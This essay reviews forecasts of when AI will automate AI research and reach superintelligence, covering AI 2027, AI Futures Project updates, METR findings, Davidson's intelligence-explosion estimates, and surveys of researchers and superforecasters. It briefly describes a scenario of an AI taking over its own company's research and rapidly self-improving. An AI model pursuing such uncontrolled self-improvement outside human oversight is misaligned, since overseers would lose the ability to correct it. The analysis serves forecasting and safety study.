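The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects that people have paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, with judges deciding whether each result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent they tested succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

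A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI needs decades of practice in each line of work. Within about a year, developers either obtained much of the data they had lacked in 2025 or found that they could do without it. It isn't clear from the scores what caused the rise, because AI companies were buying examples from experts, building practice environments and collecting records of how customers used their models, while also improving their training methods. The rise is therefore consistent with both Davidson's view that better learning methods will reduce the need for data and Reed's view that models improve at what they get to practise.

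Freelance projects are also easier to learn from than most jobs. They come with written instructions and end in a product that a judge can assess at once. An employee has to learn unwritten preferences, remember last month's mistakes and deal with the results of earlier decisions. To test Patel's idea, researchers could give agents the same clients for several months and measure whether the tenth project was better than the first.

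## What do forecasters expect, and what divides them?

Forecasts about AI that builds better AI can seem to contradict each other when they are about different events, which might come months or decades apart. One is the automation of AI research, after which a company no longer needs human researchers to improve its models. Another is superintelligence in digital work, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything a person can do at a computer. A third is superintelligence across physical and social work as well, including surgery, laboratory science, construction and diplomacy.

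The AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, forecasts several steps along this route. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines them roughly as follows:

- With an automated coder, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- A superhuman AI researcher makes human AI researchers obsolete.
- Expert-level AI (the group's term is "top-expert-dominating AI") is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
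- Artificial superintelligence beats the best humans at these tasks by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional.

Nothing on this list requires AI to do physical work. Expert-level AI falls short of superintelligence, though news reports often treat the two as the same. The group calls its step from research ability to general ability "very rough", so its dates for automated research have a firmer basis than those for expert-level AI.

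### How *AI 2027* reached its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The dates came from a calculation in the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

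People would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The forecasters guessed that algorithms would improve 5 times as fast with the coder and 25 times as fast with the researcher. Four years of work would take about ten months at the first speed and two months at the second. The forecasters allowed four months, from March to July 2027.

The next step, to an AI far better than any human researcher, would take people an estimated 19 years, or about nine months at 25 times the human pace. But the 80% range for this step was 2.3 to 380 years, or about a month to 15 years at the same speed. The scenario therefore shows only one of a very wide range of possible timelines.

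Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027* considered 2027 the most likely single year for the AI it describes to arrive, but most of them put the even-odds date later. Both can be true because that AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive much earlier than 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

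### Why the dates moved out and came back

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance of expert-level AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both forecasters' dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
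|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the delay came from correcting the group's model, not from disappointing progress. The new model put superhuman coding up to five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from reducing how much partly automated research was expected to speed up progress. The old model had left out that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before superhuman coding arrived. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, the compute needed for experiments added another, and changes to other estimates accounted for the rest.

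Faster progress in programming then led the forecasters to move their dates earlier. By April 2026, they thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Claude Code, less than a year old, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If U is the speed-up, U − 1 measures AI's contribution, since U is 1 when AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that AI would replace all human programmers when U reached 20. AI's contribution would have to grow 19-fold, which takes

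5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

and leads to the spring of 2028. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would take only 15 months. The result depends heavily on a doubling time that the forecasters estimated partly from staff surveys.

### The update of November 2026

The group changed its dates again because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace the best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a delay caused by a pause or strict regulation wouldn't show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

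When the forecasters extended the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), they got July or September 2027 for automated research. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speed gave mid-2028. The forecasters' full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched their estimate, based on METR's report, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

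The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from one company. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7. Before the METR report, even the group's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 by November. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, at least until someone repeats the measurement at another company.

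### How have earlier forecasts done?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that this average relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which the scenario depended on most, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the average to about 75%, and revenue at the leading companies overtook the prediction.

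By November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal may come from a change in how they made the estimates, because the February figure relied on the forecasters' own judgement and the November one on METR's study. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. Its prediction that the best Chinese models would trail the American ones by about six months was nearly right, as the measured gap was about seven.

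So far, the original dates look better than the later ones that replaced them. The original model was still flawed, because it left out the difficulty of finding new ideas. Its optimistic assumptions about AI's help with research may have offset other mistakes by chance. The scenario's main predictions for 2027 remain untested.

A more cautious forecast already looks too low in one respect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that AI would make research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, but Kwa's estimate of the speedup for Anthropic's researchers had already reached 2.5 times by mid-2026. The Redwood piece also predicted that Anthropic's own forecast, that AI able to do almost everything would arrive by early 2027, would prove clearly false by mid-2027.

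Forecasts that compare computers with the human brain have produced dates too far apart to help much in judging whether automated research will arrive in 2027 or 2032. The AI Futures Project says that older forecasts of this kind have held up surprisingly well. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given it even odds by 2028. But Hans Moravec, who used a similar method in 1988, first predicted it for 2010, nearly two decades earlier.

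### How much progress would follow?

Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden asked how much progress AI would make after it took over AI research, instead of when that would happen. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they give these probabilities, counting years of progress at recent rates:

| Progress | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
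| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress in four months would be nine times the recent pace. But the table implies about a 40% chance that AI never makes three years of progress within a year. The estimate covers only gains from better software, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* notes that further growth in compute would add to them.

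Davidson (2026) updated his views in *Updates from METR report*, eight days after the AI Futures Project updated its own. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research overall, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first link, because AI's contribution had grown quickly during only about two years' worth of improvement in its general abilities.

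Davidson learned less from them about whether extra labour would keep producing more research. Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labour barely matters. But a doubling of the pace doesn't show whether a shortage of compute would later limit the speed-up to, say, five times the old pace. He therefore concluded that automated research would come sooner than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards "could still go either way". Even without one, he expects automation to make progress much faster.

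### What AI researchers said in interviews

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about what they expect, and reported the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

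Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Still, 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected AI to find the second harder. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which in advance.

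Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and some feared that colleagues would think they were cranks if they discussed an intelligence explosion. Some of the difference may also arise because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and because the companies have investors to impress.

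Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only one in seven took part, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is therefore more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected that companies with AI that can do research would keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Keeping it internal would save compute and deny rivals a powerful tool, but the AI would learn nothing from customers. One company researcher thought keeping the AI internal would be a mistake, because AI companies know so little about other fields that they would gain more by working with the rest of the world.

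### Experts and superforecasters

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study to find out why forecasters disagree. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events in general.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods. If a developer uses twice as much compute and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

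When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers entirely, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

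With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed the medians. The question is also still open, since a two-year period ending before 2029 could start as late as the beginning of 2027. Progress would then have to average three times the old pace in 2027 and 2028. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old pace, though it used a different measure and covered only one company. That isn't fast enough, but it makes the 8% forecast look low.

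### The case for a slower course

Some sceptics think the evidence for early dates doesn't reflect ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He looks at the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either company's.

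A constant gap of 33 times would push the forecast dates back by only about 22 months, the time AI would need for five doublings at METR's rate of one every 131 days. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, and a growing gap would push the dates back much further. His evidence is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress, since AI can speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that assume AI will soon run whole research projects alone.

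AI academics gave much later dates in a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project. They put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on the full automation of all occupations only by 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do their jobs, so the 69-year gap partly reflects the wording of the questions. Some respondents may also have allowed for the time employers and customers would take to accept the machines.

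### Where experience enters the forecasts

The forecasts differ most clearly in what they assume could delay progress.

| Forecast | Assumed returns | Assumed delay from experiments | Resulting date or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Each doubling of research speed takes about 70% as long as the last | No separate limit from compute for experiments | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
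| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's median estimates | With better research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | Compute for experiments | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Full model adjusted to match METR's findings | Compute for experiments and time for training runs | Automated research likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 |
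| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | r of about 1.4 | None in the basic calculation | Ten times the old pace about 17 months after AI takes over research |
| Davidson and Houlden | Uncertain | No physical experiments, because only software improves | About a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one |
| METR's pilot, 2025 | Each participant's judgement | Each participant's judgement | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold acceleration before 2029 |
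| Reed, 2026 | Better algorithms can't replace missing data | Practice in the world sets the pace | No date |

The AI Futures Project's model leaves out real-world practice. It assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, so it can't produce a future in which AI has excellent algorithms but lacks examples of how people run a hospital for years. Lifland has said that modelling data properly would probably push the forecast dates back "a bit". In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that learning from all the AI agents already at work might make up for AI's need for so much data. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence by requiring at least six months between automated coding and expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations.

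Lifland also thinks the model predicts progress that is too slow because it leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats that help separately from the software feedback loop.

Davidson treats a lack of experience as a modest delay, while Reed, like Narayanan and Kapoor, treats it as the main limit. This disagreement affects the dates for superintelligence much more than the date for automated AI research. Reed could accept that AI will replace AI researchers in 2027 and still expect it to be a poor negotiator or hospital manager years later.

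None of these forecasts gives a date for superintelligence across physical and social work. METR's pilot came closest by asking about large effects on the world, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every such event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when METR asked them to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost everything, and they expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters thought that technical and physical barriers, and people's decisions, would probably prevent such rapid change.
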